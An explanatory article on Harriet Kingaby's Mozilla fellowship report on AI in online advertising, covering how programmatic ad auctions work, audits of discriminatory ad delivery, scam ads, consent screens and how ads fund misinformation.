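# Harriet Kingaby's Mozilla fellowship on artificial intelligence in online advertising

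## The fellowship, the report and how online ads are bought

Harriet Kingaby is a UK-based advertising practitioner and campaigner. Over ten months in 2019 and 2020, she studied how artificial intelligence (AI) in online advertising affects the people who see the ads. She held a fellowship for this work from the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Consumers International, the membership body for consumer groups around the world, hosted her. Her report, *AI & Advertising: A Consumer Perspective*, is dated 30 September 2020. In it she names seven harms: excessive data collection, discrimination, harm to vulnerable people, online scams and misinformation, consumers' limited agency, environmental harm, and hate speech.

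This account relies on the Mozilla Foundation's summary of the report and on Kingaby's own articles. The overview in Mozilla's online library, Mozilla Foundation's *AI & Advertising* (2020), is a less reliable guide to what she wrote that year. It includes a figure for advertising spending in 2022, so someone has revised it since.

### An advertising insider at a consumer organisation

Mozilla's call for applicants offered funding, mentoring and a ten-month term from October 2019 to July 2020. The year's theme was "better machine decision making", which Mozilla later described as trustworthy AI. Kingaby was one of ten fellows in that cohort's "Open Web" track, who worked inside civil society organisations. One fellow studied migration technology at European Digital Rights, for example, and another challenged myths about AI at Access Now. The Mozilla Foundation had developed this model with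 the Ford Foundation, its main supporter. It was meant to give the hosts technical competence and the fellows influence.

Kingaby's brief was to find the problems with targeting, personalisation and other uses of AI in advertising, and to develop remedies. It also included changing how consumer groups and advertisers deal with the chain of companies that sells online ads.

Consumers International (2019), which had over 200 member organisations in more than 100 countries, announced Kingaby's arrival on 26 September 2019. It had published *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that April, after research and workshops on how consumers experience the technology. People consulted for that study felt that too narrow a group was leading the delivery of AI. The fellowship was to continue this work by focusing on transparency and accountability, and to end in practical guidance for advertisers. Kingaby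 knew the advertising trade. Her biography for Advertising Week lists agencies including Media Bounty and Ogilvy, and she had also worked on behaviour change around single-use plastic.

### The Conscious Advertising Network

In 2018 Kingaby and Jake Dubbins of Media Bounty co-founded the Conscious Advertising Network (CAN), a voluntary group of advertisers, agencies, technology firms and civil society organisations. It followed a scandal in February 2017, when *The Times* reported that large companies were unknowingly funding terrorism through ads on extremist websites and YouTube videos.

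Sources disagree about when CAN launched, but June 2019 is the better date for the official launch. Dubbins presented CAN at a UN conference on migration in December 2018. Watson (2018), in *Conscious Advertising Network spotlights fake news and ad fraud*, put the official launch in January 2019, as did ISBA, the trade body for British advertisers and an early backer of CAN. In March 2019 Glazer wrote in *AAR is proud to support the Conscious Advertising Network* that the launch had happened in January. But LBB's *CAN Launches Ethical Advertising Initiative* (2019) reported on 13 June that CAN had officially launched at an event hosted by ISBA, and Mobile Marketing Magazine's *The Conscious Advertising Network is here, but do we need it?* (2019) followed four days later. Glazer may have meant an informal opening or the planned date.

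In September 2019, Consumers International described CAN as a coalition of over 30 organisations. That was true at the end of 2018, but by August 2019 it had 66, according to LBB's *Mere Mortals, Kindred, and Wilderness Agency Pledge Support to Conscious Advertising Network* (2019).

CAN's main tool was a set of six manifestos, on ad fraud, diversity, informed consent, hate speech, children's wellbeing and fake news. Members, who joined for free, were to write them into their internal policies, creative guidelines and agency briefs. Contagious' *Choosing better advertising* describes some of the advice. To counter ad fraud (taking advertisers' money with fake views or clicks), CAN advised companies to monitor all the ad space they buy rather than rely on samples. When advertising to under-13s, they were to use child-safe platforms that collect no data. After a six-month reporting period,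 CAN asked each member how many staff it had trained, how many briefs had included the manifestos, and whether its ethical framework had improved. These questions covered effort inside the company but not where its ads ended up, which is much harder to find out.

### How an ad reaches a screen

The difficulty comes from programmatic advertising, the automated buying and selling of advertising space, usually by an auction held while a page loads. The companies and software between the advertiser and the page go by the name of adtech. United Nations' *Advertising, Artificial Intelligence and the Global Information Crisis* (2026), a brief that UN staff wrote with CAN, sets out the chain. For a shoe company whose ad appears on a news site, it runs roughly like this:

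1. The shoe company sets a budget and a goal, and gives them to an agency or to the agency's trading desk, a team that buys ad space through software.
2. The agency loads the campaign into a buying platform (in the trade, a demand-side platform). It enters the ad, the budget and the kinds of people who may see it.
3. A reader opens an article. The news site, as publisher, offers the empty slot through a selling platform (a supply-side platform).
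4. The selling platform puts the slot up on an ad exchange, a marketplace that passes a description of the slot, and often of the reader, to many buying platforms at once.
5. Each buying platform calculates what the slot is worth to its advertisers and returns a bid, all within a fraction of a second.
6. The exchange picks a winner, and the winner's ad loads beside the article.

Data management platforms supply information about audiences, and verification services check that the ad appeared on the intended site and that a real person saw it. The shoe company's money passes through the same chain, and the intermediaries take fees before the publisher gets its share.

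On a large social or video platform, much of this happens inside one company, which runs the buying tool and the auction and owns the ad space.

Several stages of online advertising use machine learning, which is software that makes predictions from patterns it finds in past data. Profiling starts before any auction. Companies infer people's traits, interests or state of mind from data about them, and sort them into audiences that advertisers can buy.

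In the auction, the model usually estimates how likely the reader is to click or buy. Suppose the shoe company earns £20 on a sale. If the model puts the chance that the ad will lead the reader to buy at 1 in 2,000, the slot is worth £20 × 1/2,000, or one penny. For a reader with a 1 in 200 chance, it is worth ten pence, so the company will tend to win the slot for the second reader but not the first.

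So the prediction also affects who sees the ad. The advertiser chooses who may see it (targeting), and the platform automatically chooses which of those people actually do (delivery optimisation). The shoe company could target every adult in a city and still reach mostly one sort of person, without anyone at the company asking for that.

AI now also makes many of the ads. The UN brief cites a survey in which 83 per cent of advertising executives said in 2025 that their company had used AI in the creative process, up from 60 per cent a year earlier. Some products combine nearly all of these steps. With Google's Performance Max, according to the trade body IAB Europe (2025), the advertiser supplies goals and raw material, and Google's software produces the ads, bids for space and places the ads across channels.

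Lastly, social and video platforms use machine learning outside the ad sale, to rank the posts and videos around the ads. They earn more the longer people stay, so this ranking is part of the advertising business even though advertisers don't buy it.

In *Promises and Environmental Risks of Digital Advertising*, Kingaby (2021) quotes figures showing that only 15 per cent of US advertisers used some form of AI in 2018, with growth of 149 per cent forecast for 2020. She also notes that advertising had relied on algorithmic decisions for over a decade. Both can be true if the survey recorded what advertisers thought they were using, since a company with no AI project of its own could still buy ads through a platform whose models set its bids.

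It is less clear that AI improves advertising results than the sales material suggests. In a paper showcasing its industry's products, IAB Europe credits Performance Max with "significant conversion growth" for clients. The UN brief cites growing evidence against the assumption that AI-driven personalisation gets better results, though CAN also has a position to defend. Kingaby wrote in 2021 that the question was still open.

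### The internet as a commons

Kingaby's starting argument came from environmental science. In an article for Mozilla during the fellowship, Kingaby discussed the "tragedy of the commons", the theory that people who share a resource will spoil it if only conscience restrains them. Suppose an act brings the person who does it a benefit *b* and does the whole group a harm *c*, spread evenly over *n* people. That person gains overall whenever *b* is greater than *c/n*, even if *c* is far larger than *b*. If everyone acts on this reasoning, the shared resource is ruined. Much environmental regulation exists to change this calculation, for example by stopping companies from dumping waste in rivers.

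She argued that the internet, too, is a shared resource, and that advertising pollutes it. Ads fund whatever draws a quick reaction from a lot of people, so a site that publishes clickbait or fake news keeps the revenue while everyone else gets worse information. Fraudsters also profit at others' expense, through false clicks. Ad-blockers, which she said 48 per cent of 16- to 34-year-olds use, give readers a cleaner page but add to the damage by depriving stretched publishers of income.

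The analogy is a bit loose. Reading a web page doesn't use it up the way grazing uses up grass, and most of her examples are really about pollution, where one party's gain harms others. That arguably makes her case easier, since pollution justifies intervention whether or not the resource is scarce.

If conscience can't protect a commons, it is hard to see how a voluntary network with six manifestos could. The theory is too gloomy as a general law, since the political economist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries and irrigation systems that their users kept in good order through their own rules. But those users could usually see who was cheating, while buyers of online ads often can't see where their own ads went, let alone anyone else's. By 2021 Kingaby was arguing that planning and environmental law protects physical commons from free-riders but has few equivalents online.

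Kingaby wanted AI in advertising to be "net positive", a standard from sustainability work which holds that a system should, from start to finish, return more to people and the natural world than it uses up. Advertisers spent about $330 billion online in 2019, by the estimate she used, and she asked what that money could do if they treated it as a fund for rebuilding the internet, through good journalism or platforms that encourage real debate. She compared this to how willing brands had built up the market for sustainable cotton. She did not think the existing system could become net positive, because it relied too often on dubious consent, interruption and data harvesting.

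### From a planned matrix to a list of harms

Kingaby planned a harms-and-benefits matrix to make "net positive" usable. Marketers would use it to weigh an AI technique's likely benefits against its likely harms before buying it. In one of her examples, machine learning might help a job advert on a social platform reach more people but also go against the company's own diversity strategy. The matrix would also prompt a company with carbon targets to ask a new AI supplier about renewable energy, or a company advertising in India to consider how digitally literate its audience was. Consumer groups could also use the matrix to ask brands informed questions.

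The finished report probably does not contain the planned matrix. Neither the Mozilla Foundation's summary nor the article in which Kingaby presented the report to the advertising trade mentions one. Both describe the seven harms and a call for mediated forums where digital rights groups, consumer experts, funders, publishers and advertisers would address them together. The reason the plan changed is not known. A matrix of this kind would be difficult to produce because there is no agreed way to compare, for example, a tonne of carbon with a job advert that women never saw. The benefits also go mostly to the advertiser, while the harms fall on other people.

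Kingaby used Consumers International's Digital Trust Framework to frame the report, according to the Mozilla Foundation's review of the fellows' work. This is probably the scheme in which Consumers International identified ten areas where governments and companies needed to act to earn consumers' trust. Its premise was that digital firms should stop acting without permission and asking forgiveness afterwards. Starting from that premise leads a writer to look for ways advertising fails consumers, which may partly explain why the report reads as a list of harms and does not weigh them against benefits.

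Much of the research seems to have consisted of gathering information on existing patents, lawsuits, products and reform initiatives. Some of the patents were for capturing facial data through home televisions to target ads. The statistics Kingaby quotes in her articles come from other people's studies, so their reliability depends on those studies.

She also consulted people directly, though it is unclear how widely. She announced workshops in London, Delhi and Singapore, but only the Delhi one has a clear public record. The Internet Democracy Project's *Roundtable on AI and Advertising* (2020) lists a half-day session at the India Habitat Centre in New Delhi on 20 February 2020, which Kingaby hosted with another Mozilla fellow, Divij Joshi. It was for a small, select group from law, consumer protection, digital rights, AI and advertising. The session followed the Chatham House Rule, which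 lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

The fellowship also produced a policy brief for European lawmakers, which Kingaby wrote with another fellow, Frederike Kaltheuner. They introduced it on Mozilla's site as "Ad Break for Europe". Kingaby also spoke at the Mozilla Festival about alternative ways to fund the web, and presented her findings in a webinar for members of the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA). The page for the webinar recording, WFA's *AI & advertising, a consumer perspective* (2020), is dated 25 November 2020.

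## How targeting and delivery can harm the person who sees the ad

Five of the seven harms Kingaby identifies directly affect the person who sees the ad: excessive data collection, discrimination, harm to vulnerable people, scams and limited agency. Most of them involve the platform predicting how someone will respond to an ad.

### Excessive data collection

According to the Mozilla Foundation's summary, Kingaby objects that people have no meaningful say over how much data they hand over, to whom or for what. Newer research suggests that the ads themselves can also reveal a person's profile.

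*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider could work out private facts about people from only the ads in their Facebook feeds. The data came from the Australian Ad Observatory, whose volunteers answered a questionnaire about themselves and installed a browser plugin that recorded the ads they saw. After filtering, the dataset held about 435,000 ad views by 891 people between 2021 and 2023.

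They gave the ads to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model with no special training for the task. The model first turned each ad's pictures and text into a short description. From the descriptions in one browsing session, it then guessed the viewer's traits and summarised its reasons. Finally, it combined the summaries from all of a person's sessions into one profile. The researchers compared the results with two ways of guessing from national statistics, without looking at any ads:

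| Trait | Gemini correct | Random guesses in national proportions correct | Most common national answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 50% | 36% |
| Age bracket | 41% | 15% | 21% |
| Education | 45% | 27% | 22% |
| Employment | 62% | 47% | 57% |
| Party preference | 40% | 20% | 3% |
| Income bracket | 9% | 8% | 9% |

The ads clearly carried information about age, education and politics, but hardly any about exact income. The model's 75 per cent accuracy on gender is a smaller gain than it looks, because the volunteers were an unusual group. Guessing the most common gender nationally was right for only 36 per cent of them, so always guessing the other would have been right for about 64 per cent. Chen and colleagues' phrase "high accuracy" is also generous for party preference, which the model got wrong more often than right.

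Newer models may do better on some traits. In a test on 100 single sessions, GPT-5 identified gender 76 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 74 per cent for human judges. It identified party preference 25 per cent of the time, the same as the human judges.

An attacker could collect the ads through a browser extension such as an ad-blocker or coupon finder, which already has permission to read web pages. The researchers simulated this attack, which shows that it is feasible but not that anyone is doing it. They also didn't separate the effect of advertisers' targeting from that of the platform's delivery. Still, the work shows a weakness in privacy rules that only restrict targeting. Meta removed options for targeting people by political belief, religion or health in 2022, but ads can still reveal a trait even if advertisers can't target it.

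Chatbots give advertising systems another source of data in what people tell them. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's exchanges with its AI assistant to personalise their ads, with exceptions for some sensitive subjects and some regions. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of ads in ChatGPT that would match the conversation, and promised not to share conversations with advertisers. That promise addresses only part of Kingaby's complaint, since the platform still uses what someone typed to choose an ad.

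### Discrimination

Kingaby argued that personalisation inherently restricts the products, services and content people see, and that this could lower their aspirations. Nearly all targeted advertising does restrict what people see. This is often harmless, as when someone misses an ad for golf clubs, but it matters much more when the ad is for a job, a home or a loan.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule by which Meta ranks the ads competing for a slot:

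*total value = advertiser's bid × predicted response rate + quality score*

Suppose an employer bids $10 a click for a job ad and opens it to everyone. The platform predicts that 3 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women will click, so showing the ad is worth $10 × 0.03 = $0.30 for a man and $10 × 0.02 = $0.20 for a woman. A rival ad is worth $0.25 a view for both. If all the ads have the same quality score, the job ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, so only men see it.

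The auction has turned a small difference in interest into the complete exclusion of women. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 30 men and 20 women would have clicked, so women make up 40 per cent of the interested people but none of the audience. To reach women, the employer would have to bid more than $12.50 a click. Real auctions involve many rivals with different bids, so the skew is usually partial.

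Kaltheuner writes in *How online ads discriminate* that other advertisers' bids can also skew a job ad's delivery towards men, even when women are equally interested. If a cosmetics company will pay $0.35 a view to reach women, it outbids the job ad even at a 3 per cent click rate.

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) found both effects on Facebook. The researchers spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, keeping the targeting the same while changing the budget or content. Identical ads reached an audience that was over 55 per cent male on very low budgets and under 45 per cent male on high ones. Changing the content had a much larger effect. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 per cent male for ads for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for jobs with taxi companies.

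In one experiment, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images over 98 per cent transparent, so people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the ads differently. Viewers couldn't have been reacting to the pictures, so the platform's software had probably classified the images and predicted who would find them relevant.

These experiments are now history, and Meta has since changed its system. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, it adjusts bids on housing ads to bring the audience closer to the mix of people who could have seen the ad. The settlement measures the gap, which it calls variance, like this:

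*variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |group's eligible share − group's delivered share|*

If men and women each make up half of the eligible views but women get 60 per cent of the actual ones, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 per cent.

To test the system from outside, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things such as a hair product, golf and university courses. They declared one ad in each pair to be a housing ad, which switched the system on for that ad. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, to audiences the researchers had balanced by race and gender using North Carolina voter records. In all 18 pairs used to measure racial variance, it was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. Gender variance was mostly small even without the system.

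On average, ads under the system reached 9.8 per cent fewer people, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12 per cent. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, the result was more equal, but both groups saw less of the ad. The settlement also measures balance by views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced.

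Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seems to do much less. The hair-product ad's audience was 60 to 65 per cent Black without the system, 55 to 60 per cent when it was declared as a job or credit ad, and 43 to 44 per cent when it was declared as a housing ad. This comparison covered only one ad with three audiences. The variance figures are also less reliable because the researchers had to estimate the mix of the eligible audience from results with the system on. The findings on reach and cost don't depend on that estimate.

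Imana and colleagues split the budget between groups, which stops the money from shifting towards one of them. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a similar test in a real campaign offering resources to small business owners. The split included people whose demographics the platform didn't know, and it reduced the skew while limiting the extra cost.

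Platforms have a financial reason not to do this unprompted, because equal delivery earns less when groups respond at different rates, even if every prediction is correct. In the example above, showing the job ad to a woman would earn the platform $0.20 for the view instead of $0.25.

Strong evidence supports the narrow form of Kingaby's claim, that platforms can skew access to opportunities without any advertiser asking them to, but the audits don't measure aspirations. Most of this evidence concerns Facebook in the United States, and Kaltheuner warns against assuming that other platforms behave the same way.

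### Harm to vulnerable people

The ranking rule can also harm vulnerable people. A gambling company will pay well for customers who bet heavily, and a person with a gambling problem may be especially likely to click. Both facts raise the ad's value, and the formula doesn't distinguish compulsive gamblers from other eager customers.

Kingaby warned that advertising may encourage compulsive behaviour, mental health problems and unsustainable consumption. The evidence for these harms is thinner than for discrimination. Kaltheuner cites people with gambling addictions in the UK who felt bombarded by gambling ads during the pandemic, and people with eating disorders who found diet ads on TikTok and Instagram distressing. In a preliminary check of the Australian data, Chen and colleagues found that socioeconomically vulnerable groups saw more gambling ads, but this can't show whether the ads led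 anyone to gamble more.

Kingaby also warned about advertising that uses people's emotions. According to the Mozilla Foundation's summary, companies already use data that predicts when people are in particular emotional states. She also wrote of "plans" to choose ads based on the emotions on people's faces at home, which fits the television patents she had found.

A company can patent an idea without ever building it, and neither Kingaby's article nor Mozilla's summary names a television that targeted ads in this way. The Austin Chronicle's *Facial Recognition Software and You* (2017) reported that advertising agencies held most of the patents on emotion-linked facial recognition, which shows the industry was interested. In 2015, the television ratings company Nielsen bought Innerscope Research, which tracked viewers' emotions through skin sweat and eye movements, but Brueck (2016) reported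 that Nielsen had not yet used these methods in any of its standard ratings. Using them in ratings would still have been audience research, not choosing an ad for an individual viewer because they were sad.

It is also doubtful that the technology can do what its makers promise. The Good Robot podcast's *Hot Take* episode calls tools that read emotions from faces scientifically suspect, and Kingaby complained that facial recognition startups were reviving debunked science such as phrenology. If they are right, a more likely harm is that a system misjudges people, for example by labelling a tired person as depressed, and chooses ads accordingly. Both criticisms concern faces, but "emotional AI" also covers text, voice and bodily signals, as Vian Bakir, a professor of political communication, noted in evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry.

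From 2023, Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold small businesses a service called "Active Listening". They said it used AI to pick up conversations near phones, televisions and smart speakers, and then aimed ads at the people talking. In May 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup.

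The firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that the FTC made the orders final on 26 August 2026, and that the firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Anyone who took the marketing as proof of surveillance would have been wrong, and patents for watching people through their televisions call for the same caution.

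### Scams

Kingaby listed online scams that use machine learning or deepfakes among her most disturbing findings. Since then, much more has become known about how many scam ads people see and how much platforms earn from them.

The most detailed figures come from internal Meta documents seen by Reuters, whose articles appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling and banned medical products. The company estimated that the scam ads with the clearest signs of fraud earned it about $7 billion a year and were shown 15 billion times a day.

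Meta disputes the larger figure. Its spokesman called it "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected one. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months.

The documents also show that Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud. Below that threshold, a likely scammer had to pay more to win an auction. This "penalty bid" makes some scams unprofitable, but a scam with a large enough profit margin can still win auctions, and Meta earns more from each winning ad. Meta said tests showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in its overall ad revenue.

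According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the personalisation system treats the click as a sign of interest. This is perhaps the clearest case of delivery optimisation harming the people it targets, since someone who has fallen for one scam may well fall for another.

In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) estimates that victims lose over £200 million a year to scam ads. Its *Online Paid-for Advertisements Research* (2026) includes a December 2024 survey of 4,285 adult internet users. Thirty per cent had interacted with a potentially fraudulent ad on a search, social or video service, and 26 per cent of those people, or about 8 per cent of everyone surveyed, had lost money.

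A later poll, Public First's *1 in 4 UK adults say they have lost money* (2026), gives a much higher figure, based on 2,008 adults questioned in May and June 2026. It seems unlikely that losses tripled in 18 months, so the two surveys probably measured different things. Ofcom's figure is safer for ads on large platforms because its survey was larger and specified which ads it covered.

It is harder to say how much AI has added, because criminals can fake an endorsement with or without a deepfake. In Ofcom's survey, 24 per cent of those who interacted with a suspect ad said it featured a well-known person. When asked who or what appeared in the last fraudulent ad they came across, people most often named Martin Lewis, a consumer finance journalist who doesn't appear in ads. After follow-up research in June 2025, Ofcom concluded that AI had intensified existing problems more than it had created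 new ones.

Advertisers, who are the platforms' paying customers, also have doubts about them. Ofcom's *Online Advertising Pathways* (2026) draws on 40 advertisers, who often felt that platforms cared more about revenue than about preventing fraud, though these are the impressions of a small group.

### Limited agency

Companies built consent screens to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act. Kingaby argued that these screens often nudge people into choices that suit advertisers.

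Consent screens steer people mostly by making it take more effort to refuse than to accept. A screen might offer a bright "accept all" button, while refusing means opening a second screen, working through a list of purposes and companies, and finding a grey button to save the result. The reader only wanted an article, and will have to choose again on the next site. In California, someone who does nothing has in effect agreed, because companies may generally sell an adult's data until that person opts out.

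Even with a fair consent screen, people can't easily foresee which companies will receive their data or what those companies will infer from it. Long privacy policies don't solve this. In the Cox case, the firms claimed that people had "opted in" to having their conversations monitored by accepting the terms of ordinary apps. The FTC rejected this, saying that clicking through mandatory terms is not opt-in consent to something so invasive.

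Kingaby's phrase "a total lack of consumer agency" still overstates the problem. Baiyu Chen, who led the Australian study, told the consumer group CHOICE that people can reduce their risk by limiting browser extensions and using privacy settings, but that they can't easily opt out of the advertising system altogether.

Ofcom's consumer research bears on Kingaby's argument that people struggle to get redress. Among those who had interacted with a suspect ad, 43 per cent said they reported it and 23 per cent did nothing. Of those who did nothing, 27 per cent didn't know what to do or whom to tell. Ofcom also followed 30 adults in more depth, half of whom had been victims of fraud through an ad. The victims felt they had been careful. They had checked for good pictures, plenty of followers and a working website, all of which a scammer can supply. A few heard nothing after reporting the fraud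 and had to go to their credit card companies to get their money back.

A woman who is never shown a job ad can't report the harm because, unlike a scam victim, she doesn't know that anything went wrong. Kaltheuner makes a similar point about a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney. Sweeney had noticed that ads for arrest records kept appearing beside Black-associated names on Google, but it took systematic research to show that this was no coincidence. Even then, Sweeney couldn't tell from outside whether the cause was the advertiser's choice of ads or the clicks of people searching for those names.

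## How automated buying funds harmful content and uses energy

Kingaby's remaining concerns are that advertisers' money funds misinformation and hate speech, and that the computing used to buy ads damages the environment. These harms therefore affect even people who never see the ads.

### How ads come to fund misinformation

In a programmatic auction, an advertiser mainly pays to reach a certain kind of person, and the page where the ad appears matters much less. If the shoe company's ideal customer reads a respected newspaper in the morning and a conspiracy site at night, the conspiracy site may be the cheaper place to reach them. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson says in Stanford HAI's *Digital Advertisers Often Fund Misinformation Unwittingly* that advertisers learn a lot about who sees their ads but little about what is on the sites.

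The site earns the same for a view whether or not the article is true. If it gets $0.70 per 1,000 page views, an invented story that takes an hour to write and draws a million views earns $700, while an investigation that takes weeks and draws 100,000 views earns $70. This gives the owner a good reason to invent more stories. Social platforms add to this incentive because their ranking software promotes posts that hold people's attention, as inflammatory falsehoods often do. Kingaby gives the example of Macedonian teenagers who made thousands of dollars a day from fake news sites around the 2016 US election.

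Some publishers of disinformation have other motives. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, carried ads but also had government backing, so it would suffer less than the teenagers from losing the ads.

### The $235 million estimate

Kingaby's main figure is that ads on extremist and disinformation websites bring in at least $235 million a year. It comes from Global Disinformation Index's *The Quarter Billion Dollar Question* (2019). The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) is a UK-based non-profit that rates the risk of disinformation on news sites. Its staff reached the figure like this:

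1. They gathered about 20,000 web domains that fact-checkers and others had reported for disinformation.
2. They took a sample of over 1,700 that several organisations had flagged, and estimated each one's page views from its position in Alexa's ranking of web traffic.
3. They assumed that each site earned $0.70 per 1,000 views.
4. They scaled the result up to all 20,000 domains.

The total implies about 336 billion page views a year, or 1.4 million a month for the average site. The total depends heavily on the price. GDI noted that other studies put the market average as high as $2.80, which would make the total $940 million. Some sites may earn as little as $0.01, and at that price the total would be about $3.4 million.

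GDI called its figure a lower bound because it had chosen cautious assumptions and left out payments for clicks. But sites that several organisations have flagged are probably more popular than the rest, so scaling up from them could overstate the total. Outsiders can't check this because GDI kept the full list of sites private. GDI also selected the sites for disinformation rather than extremism, so the figure only weakly supports Kingaby's point about hate speech.

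The $235 million is about 0.07 per cent of the $333 billion that advertisers spent online in 2019, but that total includes ads on search engines and social platforms, which GDI didn't count. It is 0.26 per cent of the $89.5 billion that GDI gives for programmatic advertising. The industry therefore doesn't depend on these sites and could easily afford to drop them, though the harm isn't necessarily small.

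Disinformation is also cheap to produce. The average site in GDI's estimate would earn about $11,750 a year, which wouldn't pay for a newsroom but might support one person with a laptop. Some sites earn far more. The Carter Center's *The Disinformation Economy* (2024) quotes a later GDI estimate that the 40 US sites responsible for most election disinformation earn $42.7 million a year, an average of over $1 million each.

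### The dispute over GDI

GDI also gives advertising companies a list of sites to avoid. The list had 2,400 sites in September 2022, according to slides from the Global Disinformation Index (2022). GDI compiled it with software and human reviewers, who assessed content against more than 20 "adversarial narrative" topics. These criteria look broader than GDI's 2019 definition of disinforming, which was deliberately misleading people with inaccurate information.

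The change matters in the case of UnHerd, a British comment site. Press Gazette reported that many advertisers boycotted UnHerd after GDI listed it over three articles with supposed "anti-trans narratives". UnHerd's editor, Sayers (2024), published an email in which GDI refused to change the rating. GDI sees its work as a counterweight to toxic misinformation that programmatic ads have fuelled. An advertiser may reasonably choose to avoid articles like these, but by GDI's 2019 definition, the articles would be disinformation only if they were inaccurate and meant to mislead.

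The US government went much further than UnHerd. In December 2025 it barred GDI's head, Clare Melford, and four other Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing technology firms to censor American views (Hussein, 2025, *U.S. bars five Europeans*). The chair of GDI's board, writing in Asia Times, called the ban "petty and vindictive".

In April 2026 the FTC alleged that large advertising agencies had colluded since 2018 on a standard that treated sites with "misinformation" as unfit for ads. The FTC said GDI and NewsGuard, another firm that rates news sites, had used this standard to cut off income for disfavoured political views. NewsGuard was already suing the FTC, according to Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn't Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026). All six of the largest agency groups are now under similar FTC orders. The order covering Omnicom and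 IPG came from a merger settlement in September 2025.

According to MediaPost, the terms for three of the groups bar an agency from using lists of blocked or approved publishers unless a particular client has expressly told it to develop them. This doesn't affect GDI's calculations from 2019, but it shifts more of the decision to advertisers, who often don't know where their ads run.

### Companies that fund misinformation without knowing it

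The strongest evidence that online advertising funds misinformation comes from *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (Ahmad, Sen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). They matched lists of misinformation sites with records of the ads on 5,485 websites between 2019 and 2021. The data covered 42,595 advertisers and 1,276 misinformation sites, about three-quarters of which carried ads. Depending on the industry, between 46 and 82 per cent of companies had ads on at least one of these sites.

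The researchers then looked at the 100 most active advertisers each year. In an average week, about 80 per cent of those using automated ad platforms had ads on a misinformation site, compared with 8 per cent of those that didn't use them. The difference is so large partly because platforms spread ads over many more sites, and a single ad is enough for a company to be counted. The figures give little indication of how much money each company spent there. Still, this difference would be expected if the problem came from automated buying rather than from companies choosing such sites.

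Most of the executives and managers the researchers surveyed didn't know that their company's ads appeared on misinformation sites, and they strongly preferred to avoid it. Companies may also lose customers over these ads. In an experiment with 4,039 Americans, participants chose a gift card from one of several companies. Some then learned that their chosen company's ads had recently appeared on misinformation sites. About 17 per cent of them switched to another card, compared with 4 per cent of people who hadn't received any such information.

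Ahmad and colleagues took part of their list of sites from GDI and NewsGuard, so their results depend partly on those organizations' ratings. They also quote an industry estimate that US advertisers spend $1 on misinformation sites for every $2.16 they spend on digital ads in legitimate newspapers. American newspapers earn billions of dollars a year from digital ads, so this ratio would put US advertisers' spending on misinformation sites above $1 billion a year. GDI's figure for the whole world is only $235 million, so the true total remains very uncertain.

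### AI-generated sites

Generative AI reduces the number of readers a site needs to cover its costs from advertising. At $0.70 per 1,000 views, a site needs about 71,000 views to recover the $50 a writer charges for an article, but only about 71 if software produces the article for five cents.

The 2026 United Nations brief describes AI-generated "made for advertising" sites, which exist to attract clicks and ad revenue. Its main example is Channel3Now, which falsely identified the perpetrator of the 2024 attack in Southport, England, as an asylum seeker. The claim spread quickly, and widespread riots followed. A parliamentary inquiry found that disinformation, helped by recommendation systems, had partly triggered the unrest. A person could have invented the same claim, so the case doesn't show that AI was necessary. The brief also doesn't estimate how many such sites exist or what they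 earn.

AI search summaries answer readers' questions without sending them to the publisher's page, where the ads are. The brief quotes a media company's warning that this could force a third of the Independent Publishers Alliance's members to close within a year. Publishers want compensation from AI companies, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would reduce the income from real reporting just as imitations of it became cheaper to produce.

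### Climate disinformation and hate speech

In her 2021 article, Kingaby called the spread of false climate claims the most alarming threat from advertising and AI. She argued that ads fund these claims and recommendation software promotes them because they keep people watching. She relied on the campaign group Avaaz for this but seems to have mixed up two of its reports. The one she cites for the climate finding is about coronavirus misinformation on Facebook, while her reference list includes another about climate misinformation on YouTube.

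Kingaby also thought climate campaigners were making things worse for themselves by refusing to buy ads on social networks. The platforms favour paid posts, so the campaigners mostly reached people who already agreed with them, while their opponents used ads to test which denial messages worked. As governments prepared for the COP26 climate talks, she feared a repeat of the UN's 2018 migration compact, which several countries pulled out of after a barrage of false claims.

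Her argument about hate speech has more steps, and some are better supported than others. In its summary, the Mozilla Foundation links rising hate crime to social media and to personalisation that polarises people. It also says that far-right commentators earn money from ads on YouTube and other sites, which "in turn radicalizes young people". It is fairly easy to establish that such commentators earned money, but much harder to show that the money, rather than the videos or something else in a viewer's life, radicalised anyone.

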